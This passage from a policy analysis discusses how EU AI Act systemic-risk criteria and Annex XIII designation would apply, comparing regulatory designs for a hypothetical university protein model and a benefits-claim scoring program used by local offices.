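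In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) support using the number of users as one criterion. They are concerned with slight biases that a widely used chatbot could spread among millions of people, for instance in how it presents political questions. They think such harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are almost certainly happening already. They propose that larger developers report monthly user numbers. The study does not cover the use of models in critical settings such as health care, where a few users can do a lot of harm.

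Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines exclude specialised models that lack broad abilities from this category, even if they took more than 10²³ FLOP to train (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). A model trained with less compute than that can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide enough range of tasks, according to the law firm Freshfields.

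### A protein model and a benefits program

Two hypothetical systems show how these designs would work together. The first is a protein model that a university laboratory trained with 10²² FLOP and plans to publish. It can suggest changes to viral proteins. The second is a small program that scores benefit claims. Two hundred local offices use it to make a million decisions a year, and one in a hundred is wrong.

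| Design | Protein model | Benefits program |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties | The laboratory registers it before publication and declares any sensitive data on pathogens | The supplier and offices register it; offices report decisions and appeals |
| Random checks | Likely to come too late | Likely to find the fault if inspectors sample enough decisions |
| Shared incident channel | A DNA supplier reports a suspicious order that someone may have designed with the model | Reports from several offices reveal the same fault |
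| Moving up | Before publication, because of its data or test results | When too many appeals succeed or more offices adopt it |
| Moving down | Before publication, if a review finds little danger | After a year of clean samples |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Probably impossible, because the model is specialised | Impossible, because the program is not a general-purpose model |

A regulator would have nearly all its influence over the protein model before publication. The Commission probably couldn't designate it, but a regulator with broader powers could have two biologists review the data and run limited tests. If they were worried, they could ask the laboratory to withhold the parameters or give access only to approved researchers. After publication, an inspector would usually achieve more by checking that DNA suppliers screen their orders.

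Inspectors can examine the benefits program while it is running. If they review 300 randomly chosen decisions, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. They can then look for the cause and ask the supplier to correct it for all 200 offices. The EU's rules for high-risk uses suit this program, and the Commission's procedure for designating models would add nothing useful.

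Suppose both cases arrive in the same week and the regulator can pay for only one examination that month. Delaying the benefits program's examination by a month would allow about 830 more wrong decisions, most of which the offices could later reverse. If the protein model contains sensitive data and the laboratory is about to publish it, the regulator should examine the model first, because nobody can recall it after publication. If the laboratory agrees to wait, or the data turn out not to be sensitive, the regulator should examine the benefits program first.
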